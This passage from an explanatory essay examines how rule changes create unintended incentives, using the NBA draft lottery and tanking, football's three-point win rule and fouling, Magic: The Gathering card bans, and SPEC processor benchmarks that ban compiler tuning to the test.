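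Early evidence suggested that the change worked. One analysis of play-by-play data compared the players each coach used with the best combinations available that night. In 2017–18, the six worst teams used lineups further from their best combinations as the season went on, especially in away games. This pattern disappeared in 2018–19, even though the players entering the 2019 draft looked better than those of the year before. But the analysis covers only one season before the change and one after, and it could not detect whether a team traded its good players away or left them out altogether.

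Any improvement was temporary. WTOP's *NBA's board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery* reports that in 2025–26 five teams won less than 18% of their games after the mid-season break, more teams than in any earlier season. The league fined the Utah Jazz $500,000 for keeping two top players out of the fourth quarter of two games, one of which Utah won.

CBS Sports argues that the 2019 change spread tanking, because the odds taken from the worst teams went to teams in the middle of the lottery. The odds partly support this. Before 2019, falling from second-worst to worst added 5.1 percentage points to a team's chance of the first pick, and afterwards it added nothing. Falling from tenth-worst to ninth-worst had added 0.6 points and now added 1.5. But the gain from falling one place shrank among the seven worst teams and grew only for teams ranked ninth-worst or better,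 so the change in odds cannot explain why the very worst teams kept losing.

The change also raised the number of picks drawn from three to four, which may explain it better. The worst team could now fall to fifth and the third-worst to seventh, so teams had a new reason to finish lower as insurance. Other causes were unrelated to the odds. New contract rules made the draft more valuable by making it harder to sign stars from other teams, and the 2026 draft was unusually strong. Utah also risked losing its pick if the pick fell outside the top eight.

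### The 2026 reform

On 28 May 2026 the owners voted 29–1 for a new system, the "3-2-1 lottery", which covers the next three drafts. Hoops Rumors' *NBA's Board of Governors Approves 3-2-1 Lottery Reform Plan* (2026) sets out the rules. Ten teams miss both the playoffs and the play-in, a short qualifying round for the last playoff places. The worst three of these teams receive two lottery balls each, and the other seven receive three. The teams ranked ninth and tenth in each conference also receive two each, and the losers of the two play-in games between seventh and eighth receive one each. There are 37 balls in total, so each gives a 2.7% chance of the first pick.

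The lottery now decides all sixteen picks, and even the worst team can fall to twelfth. No team can win the first pick two years in a row or a top-five pick three years in a row. If the league believes a team is tanking, it can also lower that team's odds or move its pick. Scientific American notes that tanking already broke league rules but was very difficult to prove, and the new penalties do not make it easier to prove.

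The reform gives the worst teams a reason to win, since climbing from third-worst to fourth-worst adds a lottery ball. But a team that falls from tenth to eleventh in its conference also gains a ball, though it loses its place in the play-in. Ziller (2026), in *Watching for drop-outs*, expects tanking to move up the standings to teams in that position, which is close to what Ferry predicted in 1984. A tenth-ranked team would give up a small but real chance of reaching the playoffs, so it may be less tempted to lose than the teams that had nothing left to play for.

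It is too early to tell whether the reform works. On 1 December, Engelmann (2026) wrote in *The Lottery Math That Could Shut Down the NBA Trade Deadline* that more teams seemed to be trying to win than in recent years. But tanking usually grows in the second half of a season, when teams know they are out of contention. CBS Sports also expects weaker draft classes in the next few years, which would reduce tanking under any rules.

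Some proposals for allocating draft picks use more than the final standings. *A No-Tanking Draft Allocation Policy* describes one such lottery, which favours the worst teams without rewarding deliberate losses. Other plans would count losses in a team's favour up to a certain date and wins after it, but a team that knows the date can lose until then and start trying afterwards. *Reducing the Incentive to Tank* (2026) therefore proposes keeping the date uncertain, so that for part of the season a team could not tell whether a loss would help or hurt. Early in the season, before the switch could have happened, a team would still know that losing helped.

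## Three points for a win and other rule changes with side effects

Football (soccer) leagues have also tried to change how teams play by changing how many points results earn. Until 1981 a win in the English Football League earned two points, a draw one and a defeat none. A visiting team could defend in two matches, draw both, and earn as many points as a team that attacked, won one and lost the other. Reade and van Ours (2024), in *Consumer Perceptions Matter*, explain that the league began awarding three points for a win because it wanted more goals, fewer draws and bigger crowds. FIFA, the sport's world governing body, made the same change for the 1994 World Cup, and leagues around the world followed from 1995.

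### What the third point changes

Awarding three points for a win instead of two doubles the gain from turning a draw into a win, from one point to two. A team that turns a draw into a defeat still loses one point. Suppose the score is level near the end of a match, and attacking would give a team a 15% chance of scoring the winner and a 25% chance of conceding it. On average, attacking would lose the team 0.1 points under the old rule but gain it 0.05 points under the new one.

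Once a team is ahead, another goal earns it no extra points, but conceding an equaliser means losing two points instead of one, as under the old rule. The leading team therefore has more reason to defend, waste time or foul. Its opponent still gets only one point for a draw, but gains more than before if it goes on to win.

The three-point rule can also make teams more cautious early in a match. Reade and van Ours summarise a 2004 model by Brocas and Carrillo, in which a team that keeps the score level can attack later, when its opponent has little time to reply. A late winning goal is worth more under the rule, so a team has more to lose by falling behind early.

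### Fouls in the Spanish league

Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, tested these predictions on Spanish football. Economists use "sabotage" to mean effort to make a rival perform worse. Sabotage is hard to study in offices because people hide it, but in football referees record fouls and yellow cards.

The study compared the 1994–95 season, the last with two points for a win, with 1998–99. As a control, the economists used the same teams' matches in another competition where the incentives had not changed. If fouls had risen by four per match in the league and by one in the other competition, for example, they would have attributed three of the four to the new rule.

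After the change, teams put more effort into attack but also committed substantially more sabotage, and the overall number of goals did not change. Teams that were ahead used more defenders, scored less and allowed fewer attempts on goal. The change reduced attendance, and teams that fouled more drew smaller crowds at away games. Palacios-Huerta returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Beautiful Game Theory*. Dawson, reviewing it for the London School of Economics, reports significant increases in both fouls and yellow cards.

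Del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010), in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, object to the choice of seasons. By 1998–99, FIFA had also made a tackle from behind punishable by a red card, which sends a player off for the rest of the match. The control should remove much of this problem if referees applied the tackling rule in both competitions. Del Corral and colleagues instead compared the last season under the old points system with the first under the new one, and counted red cards per match according to whether the player's team was ahead:

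| Player's team was | 1994–95 | 1995–96 |
|---|---|---|
| Losing | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Winning | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Total | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The red-card rate for winning teams nearly doubled, from roughly 27 in 380 matches to 60 in 462, while the rate for losing teams fell. Both changes fit the incentives, since leading teams had more to protect and an equaliser was worth no more to losing teams than before. The pattern held when the economists controlled for the teams, the referee, the stage of the match and local rivalries.

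Their significance tests probably overstate the certainty of these results, because they cluster observations by season and there were only two seasons. A simpler calculation from the raw counts still suggests that chance would produce such a large difference for winning teams less than one time in a hundred, but the increase in the total could easily be due to chance. The study also had no control competition. The two Spanish studies therefore have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement encouraging.

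Red cards were especially common late in matches, when losing a player does a team little harm because few minutes remain. Del Corral and colleagues suggest awarding a penalty kick for any red-card offence, wherever on the pitch it happens, which would hurt a leading team even in the last minute. But players may respond to a tougher punishment by committing different offences. After the rule on tackles from behind took effect in English football in 1998, red cards did not increase but cautions did.

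### Evidence from other leagues

Most other studies also find that the third point had little effect on scoring. England's top division averaged 2.5 goals per match in the years before the 1981 change and 2.6 in the years after. In Portugal, favourites scored more after the change, but weaker teams defended more and scored less. In Germany, winning teams became more defensive and both sides had fewer shots. *The Law of Unintended Consequences in Soccer*, which covers European leagues from 1990 to 1997, finds significantly fewer draws but no increase in goals. Teams that had relied on draws began to attack more away from home, but the greater reward for defending a lead cancelled out the effect on scoring.

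The main disagreement comes from Moschini's *Incentives and Outcomes in a Strategic Setting* (2008), which used data from 35 countries over 30 years and found more goals and fewer draws. Its sample is much larger than the Spanish one, but many countries adopted the rule at about the same time, so it is harder to separate the rule's effect from other changes in football during the 1990s. The evidence for fewer draws is fairly good, though an early English study found no fall. Whether the rule produced more goals is still in dispute.

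Some leagues went further and rewarded away wins more than home wins. From 1983 to 1986 the Alliance Premier League, England's fifth tier, gave three points for an away win and two for a home win. Home teams won 50% of matches in the two seasons before this change and 46% while it was in force, a difference that was not statistically significant. The share fell again, to 45%, after the league restored equal rewards, so the points system probably didn't cause the earlier drop.

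The system did change who won the league. With three points for every win, Bath City would have been champions in 1983–84 instead of finishing fourth, and Nuneaton Borough would have won the following year. Average attendance fell from 919 to 800 under the unequal system and recovered to 921 when it ended. Reade and van Ours speculate that supporters thought the rule was unfair. However, attendance slumped across English football in the mid-1980s, and the league's clubs also gained the right to promotion to the Football League in the same season that their attendance recovered.

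To reduce ties, the National Hockey League began in 1999–2000 to give one point to a team that lost in overtime, where previously it had received nothing. Fewer games ended in ties, but more reached overtime. Two teams that were level near the end of normal time could now play safely until overtime, when each was guaranteed a point, and then compete for the extra point.

### Rushed behinds

Kendall and Lenten, whose survey of sports rules includes the 2012 badminton matches, also describe a chain of rule changes in Australian football. A goal is worth six points, and a ball that passes through the outer posts scores a "behind", worth one. Defenders under pressure may put the ball through their own posts, which is called rushing a behind. This concedes one point, but their team then restarts play with a kick-out. Even if possession were worth nothing, rushing a behind would benefit the defenders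 whenever their opponents otherwise had more than a one-in-six chance of a goal.

Until 2006 the player taking the kick-out had to wait for the goal umpire to finish signalling the score. The league removed the wait, so a team could restart before its opponents were in position. Rushed behinds became more common over the next two years, and Hawthorn conceded 11 of them when it beat Geelong in the 2008 Grand Final. In 2009 the league banned rushed behinds unless the defender was under immediate pressure from an opponent.

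Kendall and Lenten believe the 2006 change caused the increase. This is plausible because a quicker restart makes possession more valuable, but they offer no comparison that would rule out other causes, such as coaches noticing a tactic that had always been worthwhile. The 2009 rule requires umpires to judge how much pressure a defender is under, a kind of judgement that basketball's shot clock doesn't require.

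The league made 17 rule changes in the twenty years before it set up a rules committee in 1994, and 51 in the twenty years after. The old governing council had needed a double majority to change a rule, which made changes harder to pass. Kendall and Lenten suspect that some of the 51 changes repaired the effects of earlier ones.

### False starts

Before 2003, officials disqualified a sprinter only for a second false start in the same race, and some runners deliberately made one to unsettle their rivals. From 2003, the first false start brought a warning for the whole field, and officials disqualified anyone who made a later one. This limited delays, but one runner per race could still false-start without being disqualified, and doing so put all the others at risk of disqualification. From January 2010, officials disqualified any athlete who false-started.

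The new rule ended the tactic by abolishing the free false start. It also disqualified Usain Bolt, the world's fastest man, from the 100 metres final at the 2011 World Championships in Daegu. Kendall and Lenten consider the rule a success on its own terms, but they note that it led to several prominent disqualifications at those championships. Athletes who start early by accident are now disqualified along with those who do it on purpose. Organisers have to weigh accidental disqualifications against the delays and gamesmanship that the rule prevents, and spectators who came to see Bolt might reasonably weigh them differently.

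### How good the evidence is

Rennie, Chesson and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of rule changes in football-code team sports*, reviewed 46 studies: 20 of soccer, 16 of rugby union, six of rugby league and four of Australian football. They found a high risk of bias because nobody had assigned the rule changes at random and most of the studies did not control for other things that might have changed at the same time, such as players, tactics or fitness. Rule changes sometimes altered behaviour without achieving their purpose. After one change, for example, rugby players tackled lower but the rate of concussion stayed the same.

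The review's verdict doesn't apply equally to all the research on three points for a win. The reviewers searched mainly medical and sports-science databases and left out the Spanish studies and Moschini's. They also excluded studies that only covered off-field effects, such as viewing figures. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta used a control competition to try to solve the problem that the reviewers found in most other studies.

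In 1973 baseball's American League began allowing a designated hitter to bat in place of the pitcher. The otherwise similar National League did not for decades, which makes the two leagues unusually good to compare. The American League then had higher batting averages, as intended, but its pitchers also hit more batters with the ball. One explanation is that these pitchers no longer had to bat, so opposing pitchers could not retaliate against them. The comparison is cleanest before 1997, when teams from the two leagues began playing each other in the regular season.

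Kendall and Lenten's survey cannot show how often rule changes go wrong, because they chose most of the cases for their unexpected results. Similar reforms can also turn out differently. Kendall and Lenten cite research finding that bonus points in Super Rugby, a southern hemisphere competition, changed play late in matches in the way administrators wanted. Butler and Butler (2020), in *Incentives and unintended consequences*, use rugby's bonus points as an example of a reform with unplanned effects, and urge caution even with changes that seem minor.

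### Testing a rule before adopting it

Rennie and colleagues recommend analysing a rule change before its final introduction and regularly afterwards. Kendall and Lenten want sports administrators to involve scientists, who can sometimes estimate a change's effects from existing matches. One proposal would hold football's penalty shoot-out before extra time and use its result only if extra time failed to produce a winner. The team that lost the shoot-out would then know it had to score. A statistical model suggests that the odds of a goal in extra time would triple, though only real matches could confirm this.

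Football has also tried changing the order of kicks in the shoot-out. Teams normally take penalties in the order ABAB, so the second team is often under pressure to catch up. In experiments with professional players, the team that kicked first won 60% of shoot-outs under ABAB and 54% under ABBA. Palacios-Huerta (2025), in the *Supplemental Appendix for "The Beautiful Dataset"*, describes official trials of ABBA that began in youth championships in 2017 and later included English competitions. In 36 shoot-outs, the teams kicking first and second won 18 each. He calls the trials successful and is surprised that FIFA kept the old order.

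But 36 shoot-outs are too few to settle the matter. Even if the first team had a 60% chance of winning, it would win 18 or fewer out of 36 about one time in seven. An organiser would need around 200 shoot-outs to have a good chance of telling 60% from 50%. The trial was still worth running, since it could have revealed practical problems or a very large bias.

Rare exploits are even harder to find in a trial. If the situation that makes an exploit worthwhile arises in one match in 200, a trial of 100 matches has about a 60% chance of missing it. Competitors also need time to discover tactics, and those who find one during a trial may save it for matches that count. The practice game in Syracuse before basketball adopted its shot clock had the same limitation. Kendall and Lenten accept that trials are difficult to arrange and unlikely to reveal every such case. Outside reviewers can look for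 some of them on paper, as theorists did when they constructed football qualifying tables in which a team would gain by losing.

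## Card bans in Magic: The Gathering

Sports leagues usually revise their rules between seasons. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the card game Magic: The Gathering, revises its rules several times a year because it keeps adding new cards. It released seven sets in 2026, and any of them could contain a combination that its testers had missed.

Each player brings a deck, usually of 60 cards, chosen in advance. A format is a set of rules about which cards players may use. Standard, a leading tournament format, allows only cards from about the last three years, while Pioneer, Modern, Legacy and Vintage also allow older cards. The metagame is the mix of decks that players bring to tournaments. If a quarter of players use the same deck, the others have a reason to pick one that beats it, so the mix keeps changing. Deck names often refer to card colours, such as "Izzet" for blue and red or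 "Selesnya" for green and white.

The publisher wants many kinds of deck to have a fair chance. When one deck crowds out the others, the publisher usually bans one or more of that deck's cards from the format.

### Sirlin's three criteria

David Sirlin, a game designer and former Street Fighter competitor, argues in his book *Playing to Win* that a ban must be enforceable, discrete and warranted. It is enforceable if organisers can tell when someone breaks it, and discrete if it defines exactly what players may not do. Sirlin imagines a game in which the best tactic is to repeat a sequence of five moves. Anyone banning it must decide whether to allow two repetitions, or one, or the first four moves without the fifth. A ban is warranted only if the tactic dominates the game to the exclusion of everything else, which Sirlin considers very rare.

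He criticizes players who call a strong tactic "cheap" and refuse to use it. In his view, most such tactics have counters, which players find by continuing to compete, as Command and Conquer players did with the tank rush. An early ban would remove the reason to look for counters. He accepts an exception for Akuma, a hidden character in Super Street Fighter II Turbo who was far stronger than the rest.

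Unlike badminton's rule about best efforts, card bans easily meet the first two criteria, because a card has a name and a judge can check a deck for it. The argument in Magic is therefore almost entirely about whether a ban is warranted. Players can follow Sirlin's advice to adapt only if an answer exists among the cards that the format allows. The publisher calls such answers "counterplay" and looks for them before it bans a card.

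### Win rate and play rate

The publisher relies on two numbers: how often players choose a deck and how often they win with it. A popular deck with a poor record will probably lose players without any help. A rare deck with a good record may owe it to a few experts, or to opponents who haven't prepared for it. The publisher worries when both numbers stay high and no other deck offers a reliable answer. Four cases from Standard in 2026 show how this works:

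| Deck | Period | Share of players | Win rate | Ban at the next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badgermole Cub decks | February | About 40% | Below 50% | No |
| Izzet Prowess | May | 30.5% | Slightly below 50% | No |
| Selesnya Offense | August | Second-highest | Over 57% | Yes |
| Jund Sacrifice | October–November | 7.4% | 57.6% | No |

Izzet Prowess, a fast deck full of spells that need little mana, was the favourite at a Pro Tour, one of the publisher's top tournaments. None of its players reached the last eight, and they won slightly less than half their matches against other decks. Klomparens and Klomparens (2026), of the publisher's design team, add in their 18 May announcement that two large tournaments a week later had a wider mix of decks. The publisher made no changes to the banned list for the Standard format.

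Draftsim (2026), a Magic website, expected this to shock some players, since Izzet decks together made up almost 45% of the field. The publisher counted Prowess separately from two other Izzet decks. A deck's share depends on how finely someone sorts the decks, so the same tournament can look dominated or diverse.

In August, Klomparens and Klomparens (2026) reported that Selesnya Offense had won over 57% of its matches on MTG Arena, an online version of the game, and that only one deck was more popular. A deck's win rate normally falls as it spreads, because opponents prepare for it, but Selesnya Offense's had stayed high. The deck was also a new version of a familiar one, so opponents had already had months to look for ways to beat it.

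An advantage of seven percentage points in each match makes a large difference over a long tournament. A player with a 57% chance of winning each match has about a 5.8% chance of winning at least 12 of 15 rounds, compared with 1.8% for a player with a 50% chance.

Jund Sacrifice had an equally good win rate in the autumn. *Metagame Mentor*, a column on the publisher's tournament site, Magic.gg, analysed 1,810 decks from three events and found that Jund Sacrifice had won 57.6% of its matches against other decks. It also won two of the events. But few players used it, and Karsten records in *Metagame Mentor* that its seven players at the World Championship two weeks later won 19 matches and lost 19. Thirty-eight matches are too few to prove that the deck had become weaker, and a new card set had come out in between. Still, the deck had no sustained record of dominance for the publisher to act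 on.

Waiting for a strong deck to fade does not always work. An Eldrazi deck (named after a type of creature) won 65% of its matches at a Modern Pro Tour in the summer of 2026. The publisher took no action against it in August, because other Modern decks had excelled for a weekend and then faded. On 30 November the publisher banned two cards to weaken Modern's Eldrazi decks. One was Malevolent Rumble, which the summer deck had used four copies of.

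The publisher also considers how a deck affects the people playing. In May it banned Lotus Field from Modern partly because the deck that used it took long, complicated turns, which caused problems for tournament schedules. It is watching Neoform, a Modern deck that can win on its second turn, and would be concerned if the deck regularly made up 10% of the field.

### Breaking up a combination in November 2025

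Vivi Ornitier is a creature that can produce mana, the resource players spend to use their cards. Once per turn it can produce as much mana as its power, a number printed on the card that can grow during the game. Agatha's Soul Cauldron removes a creature card from a discard pile and gives its abilities to the player's creatures that carry a certain kind of marker. When a player used the Cauldron on Vivi, each of those creatures could produce mana the same way. Two creatures with power 3 would add six mana, at a stage when a player might otherwise have four.

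The Izzet Cauldron deck could also win without the combination, so opponents who prepared for the combination still had to beat a strong ordinary deck. At each of three large Standard tournaments that autumn, at least five of the top eight players used the deck. In the 10 November announcement, Klomparens, Klomparens and colleagues (2025) concluded that players had been unable to adjust and probably never would.

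Banning either card would have broken up the combination, and the publisher chose Vivi because it was more likely to cause trouble alongside future cards. The publisher sometimes reverses such a choice. In Pioneer, it had banned Amalia Benavides Aguirre, which forms a powerful combination with Wildgrowth Walker. According to Wizards of the Coast's *Banned and Restricted Announcement* (2026), it made Amalia legal again on 30 November 2026 and banned the Walker instead.

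Banning the wrong card can leave a problem unsolved for years. In the Legacy format, the publisher wanted to preserve Entomb, a popular old card that puts any chosen card from a player's deck into the discard pile. It instead banned several cards that players used with Entomb, but the Entomb deck remained the top deck for multiple years. The publisher finally banned Entomb on the same day as Vivi.

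### Banning the likely successors

The publisher banned two other Standard cards that day because it expected their decks to become dominant. Proft's Eidetic Memory was part of the Izzet Cauldron deck, which the designers thought might still be the best in Standard without Vivi. Screaming Nemesis protected Mono-Red Aggro, a fast red deck, against both of its usual weaknesses, large blocking creatures and cards that restore life.

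Mono-Red Aggro had done badly against Izzet Cauldron, but a deck's record depends on its opponents. Suppose a deck wins 40% of its matches against the leading deck and 57% against everything else. If the leading deck makes up 40% of the field, the other deck wins about 50% overall and looks harmless, but its win rate rises to 57% once the leading deck is gone.

The objection to these bans is that they rest on a forecast. Sirlin would wait for the successor to dominate first, and players lose cards that might have caused no further trouble. The February results were encouraging. Klomparens and Klomparens (2026) reported that Standard no longer had a clear best deck and that the top eight players at a Pro Tour had used seven different decks. But nobody can tell whether banning Vivi alone would have been enough.

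The publisher used the same approach in August 2026. It banned Badgermole Cub to stop Selesnya Offense, as well as Stormchaser's Talent from Izzet Prowess and Gran-Gran from Jeskai Lessons, the other two most popular decks. This time a different deck became dominant. Magic.gg's *Metagame Mentor* (2026) analysed more than 400 successful decks from the second half of August and scored each by its wins minus its losses, counting negative results as zero. Mono-Green Landfall earned 27.8% of the points, more than twice as many as the next deck.

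In May, the publisher had said Landfall decks were likely to become the best in Standard. The versions it described used Badgermole Cub, but the Mono-Green deck turned out to be strong enough without it.

### From two dates to seven

The response to Izzet Cauldron was slow partly because of scheduling. The publisher had banned seven Standard cards on 30 June 2025, and Stein (2025), writing at the time, gave late November as the next date for bans. The publisher later moved that date up to 10 November, according to Wizards of the Coast's *Banned and Restricted Announcement* (2025). The designers admitted that the schedule had "not been ideal" and had hurt competitive Standard, especially over the previous three months.

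Star City Games' *Weekly MTG Stream Reveals Seven Tentative Banned And Restricted Dates In 2026* summarises a broadcast in which the designers said they had kept to a few ban dates so that players could safely invest in a deck for a season. But fewer people played in Standard events, particularly competitive ones, while Vivi was legal. With more dates, the publisher could have acted after two months instead of three.

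The publisher therefore announced seven tentative dates for ban announcements in 2026. If a problem is equally likely to appear at any time, players wait on average half the gap between reviews. The 19 weeks between the June and November announcements imply an average wait of more than nine weeks, while seven evenly spaced dates a year imply less than four. The time needed to gather evidence adds to both waits. The publisher stressed that it would not necessarily make changes on each date. It banned ten Standard cards in 2025, on two dates, and three in 2026, all in August. The extra dates did not lead to more bans, though the cards of 2026 may have caused less trouble.

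In August the publisher also acted on less evidence than usual. Most competitive players had spent the previous two months on Modern, so Selesnya Offense had no record at major in-person tournaments. A season of Standard qualifying events was about to begin and the next review was nine weeks away, so the publisher chose not to wait for results from those events.

Relying on online data was risky because the metagame can vary from place to place. In November 2025, Mono-Red Aggro dominated Pioneer on MTG Arena, while a tournament on Magic Online, the publisher's other online version, had five different decks in its elimination rounds. Selesnya Offense might have done worse in person, but because of the ban, nobody will find out.

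### Standard after the August bans

Mono-Green Landfall had lost its lead by early October, when Magic.gg's *Metagame Mentor* put its share of points at 5.0% and the leading deck's at 9.0%. That sample was smaller, at just over 250 decks, but the change is large. It came just after the release of a new card set, Reality Fracture, and Walser (2026) credits the set in *Reality Fracture Reshapes and Revives The Dying Standard Meta*.

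The timing supports Walser, since Standard was lopsided for weeks after the bans and became varied within days of the new set's release. The bans may still have helped, because if Badgermole Cub had still been legal, the new cards might have been too weak to compete or might have made the green decks even stronger.

On 12 October, Wizards of the Coast's *Banned and Restricted Announcement* (2026) left Standard unchanged and revised only Competitive Brawl, a format in which each deck has a lead card called a commander. The publisher banned three commanders because of their high win rates and relaxed the bans on nine other cards, which players may now include in a deck but not use as its commander.

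At the World Championship in November, the last eight players used eight different decks. The winning deck was built around a card that had been available for about a week. Of the 134 players, 24 used the most popular deck, Boros Pixie, which won 55.9% of its matches. In its last review of the year, on 30 November, the publisher again made no changes to Standard. Connolly (2026), in *Magic: The Gathering Reveals Final Ban List Updates for 2026*, reports that the publisher considers Standard to be excelling in diversity.

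### What bans cost the players

A ban takes value from people who bought a card in good faith, and buyers of printed cards get no refund. It can also make the rest of a deck weaker. One Izzet Cauldron deck that the publisher printed in November 2025 contained four copies of Vivi, four of Proft's Eidetic Memory and three of Stormchaser's Talent. Its owner lost the use of Vivi and Proft's Eidetic Memory in Standard that day, and of Stormchaser's Talent nine months later. The deck's three copies of Agatha's Soul Cauldron remained legal, but the owner could no longer play them with Vivi, the card they worked best with.

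A banned card keeps some of its value because a ban applies to one format. Players kept using Vivi in Pioneer in 2026, for example. But a card can later be banned in another format too. Anyone who moved their copies of Badgermole Cub to Pioneer after the August ban could use them there for less than four months.

The publisher can't change printed cards that people already own, but it can change digital ones. In Alchemy, a digital format, it can "rebalance" a card by changing what it does instead of banning it. In February it raised the mana cost of Val, Marooned Surveyor from two to four, which was meant to keep the card out of competitive decks without removing it from casual ones.

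Frequent reviews shorten the time that players spend in a bad format, but they also give buyers more dates to worry about. Klomparens and Klomparens acknowledged this tradeoff in February and called it "a tough line to toe". A slow schedule also hurts buyers, since a strong deck is worth little if nobody wants to play against it.

Some players blame the pace of new releases. Magic Untapped's *Magic Players React to November 2025's Banned And Restricted Announcement* (2025) quotes one who asked how a format could stabilise with "always a new set around the corner". The arithmetic supports this complaint. If Standard has 4,000 different cards, it has about eight million possible pairs, and a new set of 250 cards adds another million. The designers said they had missed the interaction between Vivi and the Cauldron in testing. Proft's Eidetic Memory was harmless when they tested it, and did not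 become a leading card until seven months after its release, when a later set added a better card to pair with it.

### Letting players vote

Smogon, a volunteer community that runs competitive Pokémon formats online, puts many of its bans to a vote. When a Pokémon seems too strong, a council of experienced players can announce a suspect test. Anyone may take part, but only players who reach a set rating in ranked games during the test may vote. A ban usually needs 60% of the votes. The council can ban the most obvious problems without a vote.

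The rating requirement partly answers Sirlin's worry about complaints from people who haven't tried to adapt, because voters must first win games in the format they are judging. But it doesn't make them neutral. Players who have mastered the current metagame may want to preserve it, and those who qualified by using the suspect may be especially fond of it. A publisher's interests are different, because it wants people to enjoy the game but also sells the cards it may have to ban. Smogon sells no Pokémon, and players on its simulator can replace a banned one for free, so a mistaken ban harms them much less.

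Smogon has also banned combinations. In 2011 it stopped teams from pairing Drizzle, an ability that brings constant rain, with Swift Swim, which doubles a Pokémon's speed in the rain. A similar rule in Magic would have let players use both Vivi and the Cauldron, but not in the same deck. However, the publisher banned Vivi to keep it out of future combinations, and this rule would not have done that.

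## SPEC's processor benchmarks and the ban on tuning to the test

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit founded in 1988, runs widely used speed tests for computer processors. It bans tuning to the test, which is much harder to detect than a banned card in a tournament deck. SPEC (2026) lists AMD, Arm, IBM, Intel and NVIDIA among the companies on the committee for its processor tests. These competitors agree on the rules together and then use their scores to sell against each other.

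Each SPEC suite is a set of programs, mostly taken from real applications such as a chess engine or a Python interpreter. For each program, SPEC divides the time a reference machine took by the time the tested machine took. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios, which for ten programs is the tenth root of their product.

A compiler translates source code, which programmers write, into instructions that a processor can run. Many translations of the same program give the right answer, but some run much faster, so compiler writers keep adding optimisations, which are methods for producing faster instructions. SPEC distributes its tests as source code so that they can run on different kinds of processor, and testers choose the compiler. Many processor makers write their own compilers. A company can therefore raise its score by improving either its hardware or its compiler, and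 SPEC intends the score to reflect both.

But compiler writers can also study the test programs. Before SPEC, many companies quoted their scores on a small program called Dhrystone, which spent much of its time copying a string of 30 characters. *gcc as benchmark?* (Mashey, 1995), a series of online posts by one of SPEC's founders, describes a compiler that padded this string to 32 characters and copied it with four instructions. The resulting scores were 30–40% higher than expected. The trick produced correct code, but it could be applied to few other programs.

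### Matrix300 and the SPEC89 average

SPEC released its first suite, later called SPEC89, in October 1989. One of its ten programs, matrix300, multiplied large matrices. It spent about 99% of its time in one small block of code, according to Gee, Hill and colleagues in *Cache Performance of the SPEC92 Benchmark Suite*.

Fetching numbers from a computer's main memory is slow, so a processor keeps recently used ones in a small, fast memory called a cache. When matrices are too large for the cache, a simple program has to fetch the same numbers repeatedly. A program that uses cache blocking divides the matrices into smaller blocks that fit, and does as much work as possible on each before moving on. With 30-by-30 blocks, it can use each number about 30 times per fetch.

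A tool called KAP rewrote programs this way automatically. Case's *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released* reports that it made matrix300 at least five times faster, and Slater (1992), in the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report, puts the gain at up to ten times. A tenfold gain on one program raises the geometric mean of ten programs by 26%, and that of the six floating-point programs, which mostly calculate with fractional numbers, by 47%.

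In January 1992 SPEC released SPEC92, a new suite without matrix300. The floating-point score of IBM's top system fell 42%, from 160.9 on the old suite to 93.6 on the new one. Slater attributes such drops mainly to the removal of matrix300. A tenfold speed-up on matrix300 would explain a drop of only about 32%, so the other changes to the suite probably mattered too. Sun's SPARCstation 2 lost 17%, which suggests that matrix300 had distorted comparisons between companies as well as inflating their scores.

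Cache blocking was a legitimate optimisation because it speeds up many programs that work with large matrices. The score was still misleading, because matrix300 made up a sixth of the floating-point average and few customers spent a sixth of their computing time on code that would speed up so much. Banning cache blocking would have discouraged a useful advance, so SPEC changed the test instead. Other programs in SPEC92 still multiplied matrices, but the floating-point suite now had 14 programs, so each counted for less.

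The input data for matrix300 were constants in the program's text, so a compiler could in principle do most of the calculation before the timed run began. SPEC also fixed this weakness in SPEC92, where programs read their data from disk files.

Not all companies switched to the new scores. Slater found IBM's press releases highlighting its combined SPEC89 score of 100.3. Sun quoted only SPEC92 scores. Slater called this laudable but noted that Sun had never managed to speed up matrix300 as much as its rivals had.

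### Eqntott and the first ban

SPEC92 kept another vulnerable program, eqntott, which turns logical equations into truth tables. Weicker (1995) explains in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence* that eqntott spent about 80% of its time in a short function that compared two lists of 16-bit numbers. Compiler writers found several ways to speed up this function, such as fetching two or four numbers at once.

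Mashey estimated that this work raised companies' overall integer scores by 20%. Those scores averaged six programs, so eqntott must have become about three times faster. He believed companies had built "very precise recognizers" for a few lines of eqntott's code, whereas matrix300 had happened to benefit from a general advance in compilers. Another engineer, Cliff Click, replied that fetching several small numbers at once is also useful for tasks such as image processing, but he agreed that compilers generally did it only for code that closely matched eqntott.

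Intel's compiler also produced faulty instructions that happened to give the right answer on SPEC's input data, so SPEC's output check didn't catch the fault.

SPEC's rules already banned software "designed specifically for any of the SPEC benchmark releases". Weicker, who represented the computer maker Siemens Nixdorf at SPEC, explained that this was hard to enforce because an unusually high score on one program did not prove a violation. A generally useful optimisation could also produce it. He proposed checking whether the compiler still translates all other programs correctly, and whether it also speeds up programs that are similar to the benchmark but not identical. For the second check, someone has to write a program that is almost the benchmark and inspect the result, which Weicker called "more of an art".

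SPEC's members disagreed about whether to rule on individual optimisations, but they agreed that a program that spent so much of its running time in so little code gave companies a bad incentive. SPEC left eqntott out of its 1995 suite and reserved the right to drop any compromised program.

### Base and peak results

While SPEC92 was in use, SPEC introduced "baseline" rules to limit what it calls "esoteric compiler technology". Since then, its processor tests have had two kinds of score.

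For a base score, the tester must use the same compiler settings for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language, apart from a few settings needed to make a program run at all. For a peak score, the tester may choose different settings for each program. Peak scores also allow the tester to run a program on practice data, record which parts it uses most, and compile it again with that information, which the base rules forbid.

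SPEC argues that any single choice of settings would seem arbitrary to someone. Base scores suit users who want a simple way to build their software, and peak scores suit those willing to spend time tuning each program. The gap between the two can be small. A result that SPEC (2023) published for a Hewlett Packard Enterprise server had a base score of 948 and a peak score of 982, which is 3.6% higher.

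The split between base and peak scores lets competitors tune for individual test programs and receive an official score for it. Peak scores are optional, but anyone who publishes one on SPEC's website must also publish the base score, so readers can see how much the tuning added. Even base scores allow some tuning to the test, since testers may try many combinations of settings and keep the one that gives the best overall result.

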